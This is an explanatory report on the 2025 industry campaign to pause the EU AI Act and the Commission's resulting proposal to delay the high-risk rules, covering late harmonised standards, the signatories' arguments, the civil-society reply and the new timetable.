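# The 2025 "stop the clock" campaign and the delay of the EU AI Act

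## What does the AI Act require, and why were its deadlines in doubt by mid-2025?

In July 2025 the heads of large European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to suspend key parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. In November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, and in July 2026 a delay became law, though it was shorter than the companies had sought.

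### What the Act regulates, and from when

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were to start applying in stages over the next three years.

The AI Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's official guide to the law. The Act bans the worst practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems on the market only if they meet requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some less risky systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, a company that offers a chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine. The Act sets hardly any rules for the rest, which is most AI.

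Most of the 2025 argument concerned high-risk systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Software that sorts CVs for an employer is high-risk because of that use. Annex I lists older EU product-safety laws, which cover medical devices, lifts and toys, among other things. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the laws require the product to pass an independent assessment before sale. The Commission's example is a safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

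During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council (where national ministers sit) added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. These are models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. A single product can involve both these duties and the duties for high-risk systems. If a software firm builds a CV sorter on a Mistral model, Mistral has the duties for the model and the software firm has the duties for the high-risk system.

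Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025), a legal blog post, gives the original dates:

| Rules | Everyday example | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | The language model behind a chatbot | 2 August 2025 |
| Annex III systems | Software that sorts CVs | 2 August 2026 |
| Annex I systems | AI safety component of a surgical robot | 2 August 2027 |

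The Act's last article, whose original text appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, sets these dates and does not delay any rule until guidance on it exists. Changing a date therefore requires an amending law. Only the Commission can propose one, as heise online's *AI Regulation* points out, and Parliament and the Council must then pass it.

### The missing standards

Article 15 of the Act requires a program that sorts CVs, for example, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't give a number. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill gaps like this. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, here CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and committees of experts from business, research and civil society draft them.

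The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's scientific service, describes what such a standard should contain. On accuracy, the standard would set out how a provider should choose a suitable measure and threshold, take the measurement and report the result. On logging, it could list the minimum to record (timestamps, software versions, users' decisions) and give steps for planning and testing the logs. According to the brief, no standard can fix a threshold for every system. Much of what an auditor can check is therefore procedural: whether the provider chose its measure by the stated criteria, ran the tests and kept the evidence.

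A company that follows a finished standard also gains a legal "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. This applies only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, so companies must wait longer after the drafters finish.

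The law binds companies whether or not the standard exists. *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that standards "are not mandatory" and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them. He granted that standards make compliance much easier. Without one, a firm has to work out for itself what Article 15 means, write down its reasoning and take the risk that a regulator will disagree. The added expense and legal risk are probably a heavier burden for a small firm than for Airbus, but they do not make the rules impossible to apply. Regnier also said that the Commission might offer temporary guidance until the standards were ready, so postponement was not the only remedy.

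In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. By September 2024 the two bodies were reporting significant delays. The Joint Research Centre attributed the delays to difficulty agreeing on which new documents the Act needed and what each should cover. The drafters could not just copy international standards, because those mostly protect the aims of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people the AI affects. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, was the obvious candidate for one of the ten areas in the request, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not fit.

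CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards and said that month that the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission nevertheless replaced its request with a new one on 23 June and gave them ten weeks to finish, with a new deadline of 31 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*). The European Parliament's research briefing on the timetable, *AI Act* (2025), confirms that they missed that deadline too.

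In September the standards bodies showed national officials slides, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), that projected delivery of the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. (The slides give the Commission's new deadline as August 2026, which does not match the text of the decision.) The Annex III rules were to start on 2 August 2026, so even without further delays, companies would have had the first standards about a month before the rules at best, and quite possibly after them.

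For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards and relied instead on a code of practice, a voluntary text that shows providers how to meet their duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was supposed to publish the code in early May 2025, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025). The code came out on 10 July, a little over three weeks before the duties began.

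National governments were also behind. They had until August 2025 to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act, but IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reported that some still had no lead regulator in June. When lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules a year later, the second recital of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributed a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in both the standards and the national arrangements.

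### Governments raise a delay

The phrase "stop the clock" came from EU sustainability law. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed a package, Omnibus I, to loosen the rules on how companies report their environmental and social impact and check their supply chains. Rewriting those rules would take a long time, so the Commission put the new dates into a separate, short directive. It gave two more years to large companies that had not yet started reporting and to listed small and medium-sized companies, and it delayed the first phase of the supply-chain duties by one year, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *EU* (2025). The Council adopted this "Stop-the-Clock" directive on 14 April, less than seven weeks after the proposal. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts 'Stop the clock' directive* (2025) attributed the speed to a compromise, among governments and among members of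 Parliament, to leave the Commission's text unchanged.

According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council approved rewritten rules in February 2026 that require sustainability reporting only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The delay had therefore kept some companies out of the rules until lawmakers removed their duty to report altogether. The EU also postponed battery rules in July 2025 and chemical labelling rules that November, so such delays were becoming routine by the time it applied one to AI.

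Poland extended the idea to technology law while it held the rotating presidency of the Council in the first half of 2025. On 2 June it presented a paper to the other governments, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025). In one line of a long table, the paper suggests reusing the sustainability mechanism to postpone laws such as the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act "if compliance tools like standards are not available". *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported this the next day as a Polish proposal and added that the Commission was already considering the approach.

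The paper itself only presents the table as a summary of ideas that stakeholders had repeatedly put forward, for further analysis. Much of that input came from business. In April the presidency had held a round table with the Commission and thirteen industry bodies, including BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. The paper does not attribute the stop-the-clock idea to any one of them. Governments were openly discussing a delay a month before the July letter, so the letter cannot be credited with introducing the idea, but governments had probably got it at least partly from industry.

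Ministers took up the paper in Luxembourg on Friday 6 June. (Some reports give 5 June, but the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2025) show that transport ministers met that day.) It was listed under "any other business", and the Council formally only took note of it. Poland's Dariusz Standerski argued for the mechanism in the public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Czechia's deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, went furthest, asking for two more years, or "at least two years" in IAPP's later account. Reports differ on whether he meant everything that did not yet apply or only some of it. Germany was open to an extension because the standards were late. Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but warned against deregulation: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

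The most important statement came from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, because only the Commission could propose a change. If standards and guidelines were not ready in time, she said, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Bertuzzi (2025) reported the remark the same day in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* and mentioned mounting pressure from the US government as part of the background. But Virkkunen also complained that the talk of delay had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the rules. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that the Commission was "heavily divided" on the question.

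A few days later, Standerski set out the difficulties in an interview reported by Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He opposed an unconditional pause and wanted any delay to depend on whether the compliance tools were ready. But companies help to write the standards, so making the rules depend on them would give companies a reason to work slowly. Standerski acknowledged the fear that a conditional date would never arrive, but also the worry that a fixed delay of, for example, six months might end with everyone in the same position as before. Legislation would also come too late to delay the rules for general-purpose models, which would start in August, because the Commission did not expect to propose any until the last quarter of the year. He suggested an informal understanding instead, under which the Commission would not take governments to court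 for failing to apply those rules. As far as Bertuzzi could establish, the Commission's internal discussions covered only the high-risk requirements.

Roccia's *A view from Brussels* observed that calls for a pause grew through June. Around the turn of the month, Virkkunen said that the Commission would decide on the high-risk rules by the end of August, depending on whether the standards were ready. CEN and CENELEC had already said in April that the standards would not be ready. In their letter, published in the first days of July, the companies welcomed the "recent discussions" about postponement.

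## Who asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and on what grounds?

On 3 July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, a company coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published an open letter titled "Stop the Clock". The signatories addressed it to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues Henna Virkkunen, Stéphane Séjourné (industrial strategy) and Valdis Dombrovskis (simplification of EU law). The Commission was already preparing a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws, and the companies wanted it to include the pause.

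The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act before "key obligations" took effect. It would have covered both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A two-year delay from the original dates would have moved the duties for general-purpose models to August 2027 and the Annex III rules to August 2028. The signatories did not mention the separate date for Annex I systems, so it is unclear whether they wanted to move that too.

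The signatories gave two purposes for the pause, "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules". These don't fit together very well, because a firm can use two extra years to comply only if it knows what the rules will be. If the Commission spends those years rewriting them, it makes sense for the firm to wait. The signatories wrote that they had "detailed proposals" for simplification but put none in the letter, so a reader could not tell which duties they meant to keep.

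Most of the letter is about competitiveness. The signatories argued that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" were upsetting Europe's balance between regulation and innovation. They said this threatened the growth of European AI champions and the ability of ordinary industries, from energy to defence, to use AI on the scale that global competition demands. They also argued that a pause would show investors that Europe was serious about simplification. The letter mentions the late standards, a more concrete problem, in only part of one sentence. It is good evidence that many large companies wanted a pause, but weak evidence that they needed one, because it gives no compliance costs and no example of a product that the Act had held up.

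For general-purpose models, the request also came too late for a new law to delay the duties, which were to start 30 days after the letter appeared. But the August date mattered less because enforcement would begin only in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025).

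### Who signed

The initiative's site now lists 58 signatories, who represent 52 companies, five associations and the initiative itself. The best known are the large industrial groups Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, Siemens Energy and TotalEnergies. BNP Paribas, the insurer Axa, the retailer Carrefour, the sugar producer Südzucker and the puzzle maker Ravensburger also signed. Arthur Mensch signed for the AI developer Mistral, Robin Rombach for the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and Mati Staniszewski for the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Many younger software companies signed too, including Personio and Celonis. The associations include the German AI Association, two national start-up associations and the European aerospace and defence lobby ASD.

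These companies faced different rules. Mistral had duties as a developer of general-purpose models. BNP Paribas had to consider the rules on credit scoring, an Annex III use. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz make products that the Act treats differently from most others in Annex I. Its requirements apply to aircraft and cars only once the Commission has written them into aviation and vehicle law, as the trade association DIGITALEUROPE explained in a paper that June. The August 2026 deadline therefore did not apply to Airbus aircraft, although it could affect Airbus as an employer that used AI in hiring.

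News reports gave different numbers of signatories. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) repeated the Financial Times' count of 44 chief executives. The news agency AFP, in The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), reported 46 "top executives". heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* also gave 46, but included associations, and Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, gave 49. Most likely, the organisers kept adding names after the first day, and some reporters left out the associations. The term "chief executives" was not quite accurate, because the list also includes heads of associations, Lufthansa's then chief technology officer Grazia Vittadini, and Maurice Lévy, who had stopped running Publicis years earlier. Kroet also named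 Siemens as a signatory, but the company on the list is Siemens Energy, a separate firm.

General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, launched the coalition with more than 60 companies at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who led the firm's European business, signed both the launch statement and the July letter. The coalition's stated aim was to get established industries to adopt AI faster and work with European start-ups, which was broader than deregulation. It now has over 110 supporting organisations, about twice as many as signed the letter, so supporting the coalition did not mean backing the pause.

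General Catalyst, which organised the coalition, had a financial interest in the outcome. It had led the large 2024 funding round for Mistral, the coalition's most prominent AI developer. It had also helped to build the case about standards through a March 2025 study of their delay, which Robert Kilian and two co-authors wrote for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* from ERT, a group of large European industrial companies, cites the study in a footnote. Kilian signed the July letter for the German AI Association. These links do not make the study wrong, and the standards were late by any account, but the investor, the study and the letter were not independent of one another.

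Mistral's behaviour suggests that the general-purpose rules were not an urgent obstacle for it, and that it may not have needed two more years. The code of practice came out a week after the letter, and Mistral signed it within weeks. Signing did not formally contradict the letter, since a company can ask lawmakers to postpone a duty and still agree to a way of meeting it.

Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company and another signatory, said in Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) that his firm was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act". But a company that makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's AI system takes on the heavier duties of a provider, and Weber said nobody could tell him what that term meant. He also worried that the 27 national regulators would each interpret the law differently. A pause by itself would not solve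 either problem, though clear guidance could solve the first and coordination between regulators the second.

### A pause or a rewrite?

Other business groups had been asking for a delay for weeks. On 6 June, Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce "strongly" supported Poland's stop-the-clock idea. On 26 June, CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, many of them American, urged EU leaders at a Brussels summit to instruct the Commission to change the timetable.

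Four days later, start-ups and investors published their own letter in Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, had begun drafting it after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. He collected close to 30 names in a few days, among them Anton Osika of Lovable and executives from Synthesia and Legora. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's next company, made the group's main argument, which was that bigger firms could afford lawyers and compliance staff, so a rushed start would lead to "less innovation and more concentration".

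The start-ups also warned that the unfinished code of practice would leave Europe with a patchwork of national rules. They were mixing up the Act's rules for general-purpose models with its rules for high-risk systems. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, so a late code would not by itself have produced 27 versions of those rules. The worry makes more sense for high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise.

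Trade associations set out longer lists of demands in DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) and in *AI Act Simplification* (2025) by Bitkom, the German digital industry association. Small technology companies had their own letter, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's undated *Help Europe Lead in AI*. The groups disagreed about how long a delay should last, and even more about whether the law itself should change.

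| Who asked | Delay sought | Rules to delay | Changes to the law itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Champions Initiative | Two years | High-risk and general-purpose | "Further simplification", no details |
| Start-up letter in Sifted | A "well-calibrated pause" | The Act's rollout | Clearer rules, no detailed list |
| CCIA Europe | Until the missing elements are in place | The Act's remaining rollout, including general-purpose | "Pause and simplify" |
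| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | To August 2027 at least, and until six months after standards and other tools are ready | High-risk | None |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Until 12 months after each standard is published | High-risk | A long list |
| Bitkom | At least 24 months | High-risk, plus transparency duties for an unstated period | A long list |

The small companies' alliance came closest to asking only for more time. It called standards the only clear path to compliance for small firms and argued that a delay would strengthen the Act. It asked for a delay until at least August 2027, a year earlier than the date in the Champions' letter, though its condition about standards could have made the delay longer.

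Bitkom explained why the pause should last two years, which the July letter did not. It expected the full set of standards no earlier than December 2026. Citing the study by Kilian et al., it added that a company often needs more than 12 months to adopt a single standard, and that high-risk systems would involve around 35 of them. On those figures, August 2028 is a reasonable date. But Bitkom is an interested party, and its reasoning assumes that companies start work only when a standard is final. They can start earlier, using drafts and the Act's own text.

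DIGITALEUROPE preferred an automatic rule to a fixed date. Each requirement would apply one year after the matching standard appeared. It argued that this would be better than a series of emergency delays, pointing out that the EU had repeatedly postponed its medical-device rules because the necessary assessment bodies were not ready.

Both associations also wanted to abolish the Act's own remedy for late standards, the "common specifications" that Article 41 lets the Commission write. These give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The associations argued that such a fallback discourages companies from investing in the standards process. That argument may have some merit, but without a fallback, DIGITALEUROPE's plan would have had the same weakness as Poland's conditional delay, since slow work on the standards would have postponed the rules. In a footnote,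 DIGITALEUROPE acknowledged that companies could already comply by other means, with more effort.

Most of their other demands concerned the Act's content rather than its timing. They wanted to end the public registration of Annex III systems and authorities' access to source code. They also wanted medical devices and machinery treated like cars and aircraft, so that AI requirements would apply to them only through later changes to each product law. The AI Act would then have set no fixed date for those requirements to apply to a surgical robot, for example. DIGITALEUROPE also proposed replacing the Act's fundamental rights assessment, which covers a whole AI system, with the existing data protection assessment, which covers how an organisation handles personal data. Long passages of the two papers match almost word for word, so the papers should not count as two independent judgements.

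The heads of the German technology companies Siemens and SAP did not sign the July letter. They told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that the rules needed a fundamental revision, according to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*. Roland Busch of Siemens said he had refused to sign an industry letter because a pause alone did not go far enough, and he did not want to face the same law, or a stricter one, afterwards. It isn't certain which letter he meant. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* connects his refusal with a letter from companies including Google and Meta, neither of which signed the 3 July letter. Busch also criticised the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products, calling it "toxic" for digital business models.

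Large companies were objecting to the law before it had any deadlines. heise online reports that more than 150 managers asked lawmakers to rethink the planned AI rules in 2023. The late standards gave the groups that wanted a rewrite a good opportunity to reopen this older argument. The small firms' alliance had a narrower complaint, which finished standards and working authorities could have resolved.

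### The opposing letter, and who delayed the standards

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts replied with EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi is a network of digital rights groups. The other signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC, the public-service union federation EPSU and legal scholars such as Mireille Hildebrandt and Karen Yeung.

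They argued that nobody had produced credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and that a "targeted" change could grow into a broader one. They cited the sustainability package, which they said had gone far beyond its original aims. It had also led the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, to open an inquiry into how the Commission prepared it. They asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any proposal. They also complained that the Commission had still not set up the advisory forum through which civil society was supposed to help implement the Act.

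They called it "especially regrettable" that industry wanted a delay because of missing standards when industry actors were, in their view, "mainly responsible for delaying this process".

The signatories gave no direct evidence for this claim, but just before it they cited *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying and also signed the letter. *Bias baked in* examined JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts the AI standards. The committee does not publish its members' affiliations, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and similar sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. The sample relies largely on what people write about themselves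 online, and the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200.

The Commission first agreed that industry had a majority, and defended this as natural for highly technical work. But in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited an internal committee questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both results could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants with industry, and without them its corporate share falls to 38%. If some consultants were classed as independents in the questionnaire, that would explain much of the disagreement. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are on an internal platform.

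Headcounts also understate large companies' influence, because national standards bodies cast the votes and a multinational with offices in several countries can join several of them. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. The Commission, however, noted that a small-business organisation led the working group on risk management and quality management.

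None of this shows who caused the delay. The best evidence is a dispute over the quality management standard. According to an expert on the committee, large US technology companies pushed to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission later judged unsuitable. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that companies were stalling to keep the work at international level, where they have more influence. This is unproven, and companies that already followed the standard could have pushed for it just as hard without meaning to stall.

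Other explanations do not single out industry. In the Council of the EU slides from September 2025, the standards bodies blamed the novelty of the subject, the time consensus takes and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, lists similar causes and adds the bodies' limited resources and an already tight timetable. Hallensleben (2025), the committee's chair, described divisions between safety and security specialists and, within industry, between large and small companies and between firms that build AI and firms that use it.

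Some of the blame also went to Brussels. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* criticised a decision to halt work that the European committees had been doing in parallel with international bodies, arguing that this left working groups unsure how to continue and could waste years of effort. DIGITALEUROPE called timely standards a "shared responsibility between industry and the Commission".

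Companies contributed to the delay in the standards, and in one important area they probably caused much of it, but the evidence doesn't show that they were mainly responsible. The charge also applies much more to some of those who asked for a pause than to others. A ten-person start-up that had never sent anyone to a standards meeting had no part in the delay, but would still have had to comply without the standards.

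Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about the committee to the European Ombudsman a week after the civil-society letter. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration, but had examined only transparency and inclusiveness and did not try to determine who had slowed the work.

In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed draft standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The wider working groups would then see the texts only for information and final comments. The boards evidently thought that drafting in large groups was part of the problem. This was awkward for the civil-society groups, which wanted the rules to start on time but also more people to have a say in the standards.

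## Why did the Commission refuse a pause in July and propose a delay in November?

The Commission rejected a pause on 4 July 2025, the day after the companies published their letter. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). On 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

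The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Regnier gave a legal reason for the refusal in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). Parliament and the Council had set the dates and the Commission had to enforce them, so there was "very little we can do about it". That was true only while the law stayed the same, and the Commission itself could propose changing it. In the same answer, Regnier mentioned the omnibus planned for later in the year as a chance to discuss administrative burdens. Another spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that "all options remain open" for that package, IAPP reported.

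A journalist then asked whether the Commission would still decide in August, as Virkkunen had promised earlier that week. According to the journalist, she had also said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier did not repeat or withdraw the promise. He said the standards "will be ready when they will be ready". He had ruled out ignoring the dates in the Act but had not ruled out amending them.

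The rules for general-purpose models started on schedule on 2 August 2025, with no grace period. The law firm King & Spalding had told its clients to expect this in *No stop the clock for the EU AI Act* (2025). Regnier had offered flexibility only on the code of practice. Because the code was voluntary, the Commission was willing to discuss when signatories would start following it.

### What changed between July and November

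The clearest change was that the standards fell further behind. In June, Virkkunen had said that the Commission might postpone parts of the Act if the standards were not ready. By September the standards bodies had missed a second deadline, which met her condition, and the Commission later gave the missing standards as a main reason for the delay. No other explanation was both named by a Commission official beforehand and cited by the Commission afterwards.

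The late standards do not fully explain the change, though. Anyone following their development already knew in July that they would be late. The Commission could also have written common specifications itself or issued temporary guidance, but it chose to propose a delay, which several powerful governments and companies were requesting by then.

The American companies Alphabet and Meta had urged a delay in the days before the July refusal, according to *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, a Reuters story carried by Citizen Digital. In August, President Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries with laws aimed at American technology companies. The Commission answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate its own market, Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*.

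In early November, a senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels and Washington had been discussing changes to the Act and other digital laws. The article, which The Irish Times republished as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), also said EU officials were wary of provoking American retaliation. The official's account is good evidence that the two sides discussed the Act, but it does not establish that Washington asked for a delay to the high-risk rules or that the Commission changed its draft in response.

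The proposal's content is also hard to explain by American pressure alone. The Commission did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, which apply directly to Google and Meta as developers, even though enforcement of those rules had not yet begun. The delay would benefit American firms that sell high-risk systems, as well as their European competitors.

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for a pause on 16 September at a conference on the Commission's progress in carrying out his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He said that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications", but that the high-risk stage "should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks". His request was narrower than the one the companies had made in July, and closer to what the Commission later proposed.

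Even so, the evidence shows only that Draghi spoke first. The Commission's internal discussions had already focused on the high-risk rules in June. Draghi doubted the rules themselves, whereas the Commission later said that companies lacked the tools to follow them. Six days after Draghi's speech, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told members of Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table". Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) treated this as another refusal, but his words did not rule out a partial delay.

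The Commission opened a consultation on the day of Draghi's speech and closed it on 14 October. It received 513 responses, according to the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). A separate panel of small firms produced another 106. But the consultation covered the whole digital simplification package, including data and cybersecurity law, so the 513 responses don't show how many people or organisations wanted to delay the AI Act.

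The Commission wrote that its consultations had revealed the lack of standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Both problems were public knowledge by June, so the Commission can hardly have first learned of them from the consultations, though the responses may have strengthened the case for a delay.

Commission staff also held "a large number of bilateral meetings" with stakeholders in 2025. The memorandum doesn't name any of the people or companies they met, so it doesn't show whether the signatories of the July letter, American firms or anyone else secured a particular change.

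News of a draft leaked on 7 November, when the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering a one-year "grace period" for high-risk systems. Asked about the report, Regnier said that "a reflection is still ongoing" about delaying "targeted parts" of the Act (Nolan, 2025, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*). He added that the Commission had made no formal decision, so Virkkunen's August date had passed without one.

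The Commission was still revising the text at this point. The draft seen by the Financial Times would have given companies with generative AI systems already on the market an extra year to adapt to new transparency rules, but the published proposal gave them six months to start marking their systems' output as artificial. The leaks therefore show that the text changed late, but not who asked for the changes.

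### France and Germany

On 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, backed a delay because the Act came with "too many uncertainties". Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, agreed. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) reported that he wanted companies to build products first and then look carefully at whether they were safe. His position goes further than a complaint about late standards, because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to deal with risks before sale.

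Heise's *Sovereignty Summit* reported that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron also welcomed the postponement. They already expected it, and their statements in Berlin came too late to have produced the proposal. Armangau and Genovese had already seen a draft that moved the rules for uses such as CV sorting to December 2027. That was four months later than the one-year delay the two governments supported, according to *12-month delay for EU AI Act’s high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025).

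Governments probably had more influence earlier. Sweden and Czechia had spent months arguing for a delay, and Germany had called for one before France did, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. On 29 August, France and Germany announced they would send the Commission a joint proposal for simplifying EU digital law, "in particular regarding AI" (Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*). The Commission also asked governments for their views in Council working groups in June and September.

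Any amendment needed the Council's approval, so the Commission had a strong reason to propose the delay that the two largest member states wanted. This is an inference from how the EU makes laws, since Commission officials publicly gave only the practical reasons. But it would explain why the Commission preferred a delay to the other remedies for late standards.

### How the proposed delay worked

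The Commission did not simply choose new dates. It proposed a mechanism that linked the start of the high-risk rules to the tools companies needed in order to comply:

1. The Commission would assess whether enough support was available. This could include harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines.
2. If so, it would adopt a formal decision confirming this.
3. The rules would then apply six months later to Annex III systems and 12 months later to Annex I systems.
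4. If the Commission had made no decision, or made it late, the rules would apply anyway from a final date.

| | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that sorts CVs | AI safety component of a surgical robot |
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start after a Commission decision | 6 months | 12 months |
| Latest possible start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

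If the Commission had decided on 1 March 2027 that the tools were ready, a firm selling CV-sorting software would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, and the maker of a surgical robot from 1 March 2028. If the Commission had waited until 1 October 2027, the software firm's six months would have run until April 2028, past the final date of 2 December 2027. The firm would have had to comply from that final date, only two months after the decision.

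A company making plans in early 2026 could not have known which of these would happen. Following the progress of the standards would not have told it the date, because the Commission could have relied on its own guidelines and started the countdown before the standards were finished. The deadline for Annex III systems also remained 2 August 2026 until the proposal became law. A cautious firm therefore had to prepare for August 2026, even though it might have until December 2027, or until some date in between with six months' notice.

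Six months was also short by the industry's estimates. Bitkom had said companies often need more than a year to adopt a single standard, and Virkkunen had reportedly suggested a year. The closest of the summer's demands came from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which had asked for six months after the standards and other tools were ready.

The mechanism had an advantage over a simple two-year pause because the rules could have started early if the tools had arrived early. Its final dates would also have stopped companies from postponing the rules indefinitely by working slowly on the standards, which was the main weakness of Poland's conditional delay. But the mechanism gave companies less certainty than a fixed date would have, and Parliament and the Council later replaced it with fixed dates.

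### Savings without an impact assessment

The Commission argued that starting the rules without standards, guidance or working national authorities would raise compliance costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. It estimated that the proposal could save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. That range covers the whole proposal, not just the delay, and counts only savings. It leaves out harms such as a faulty CV sorter rejecting a job applicant in 2027.

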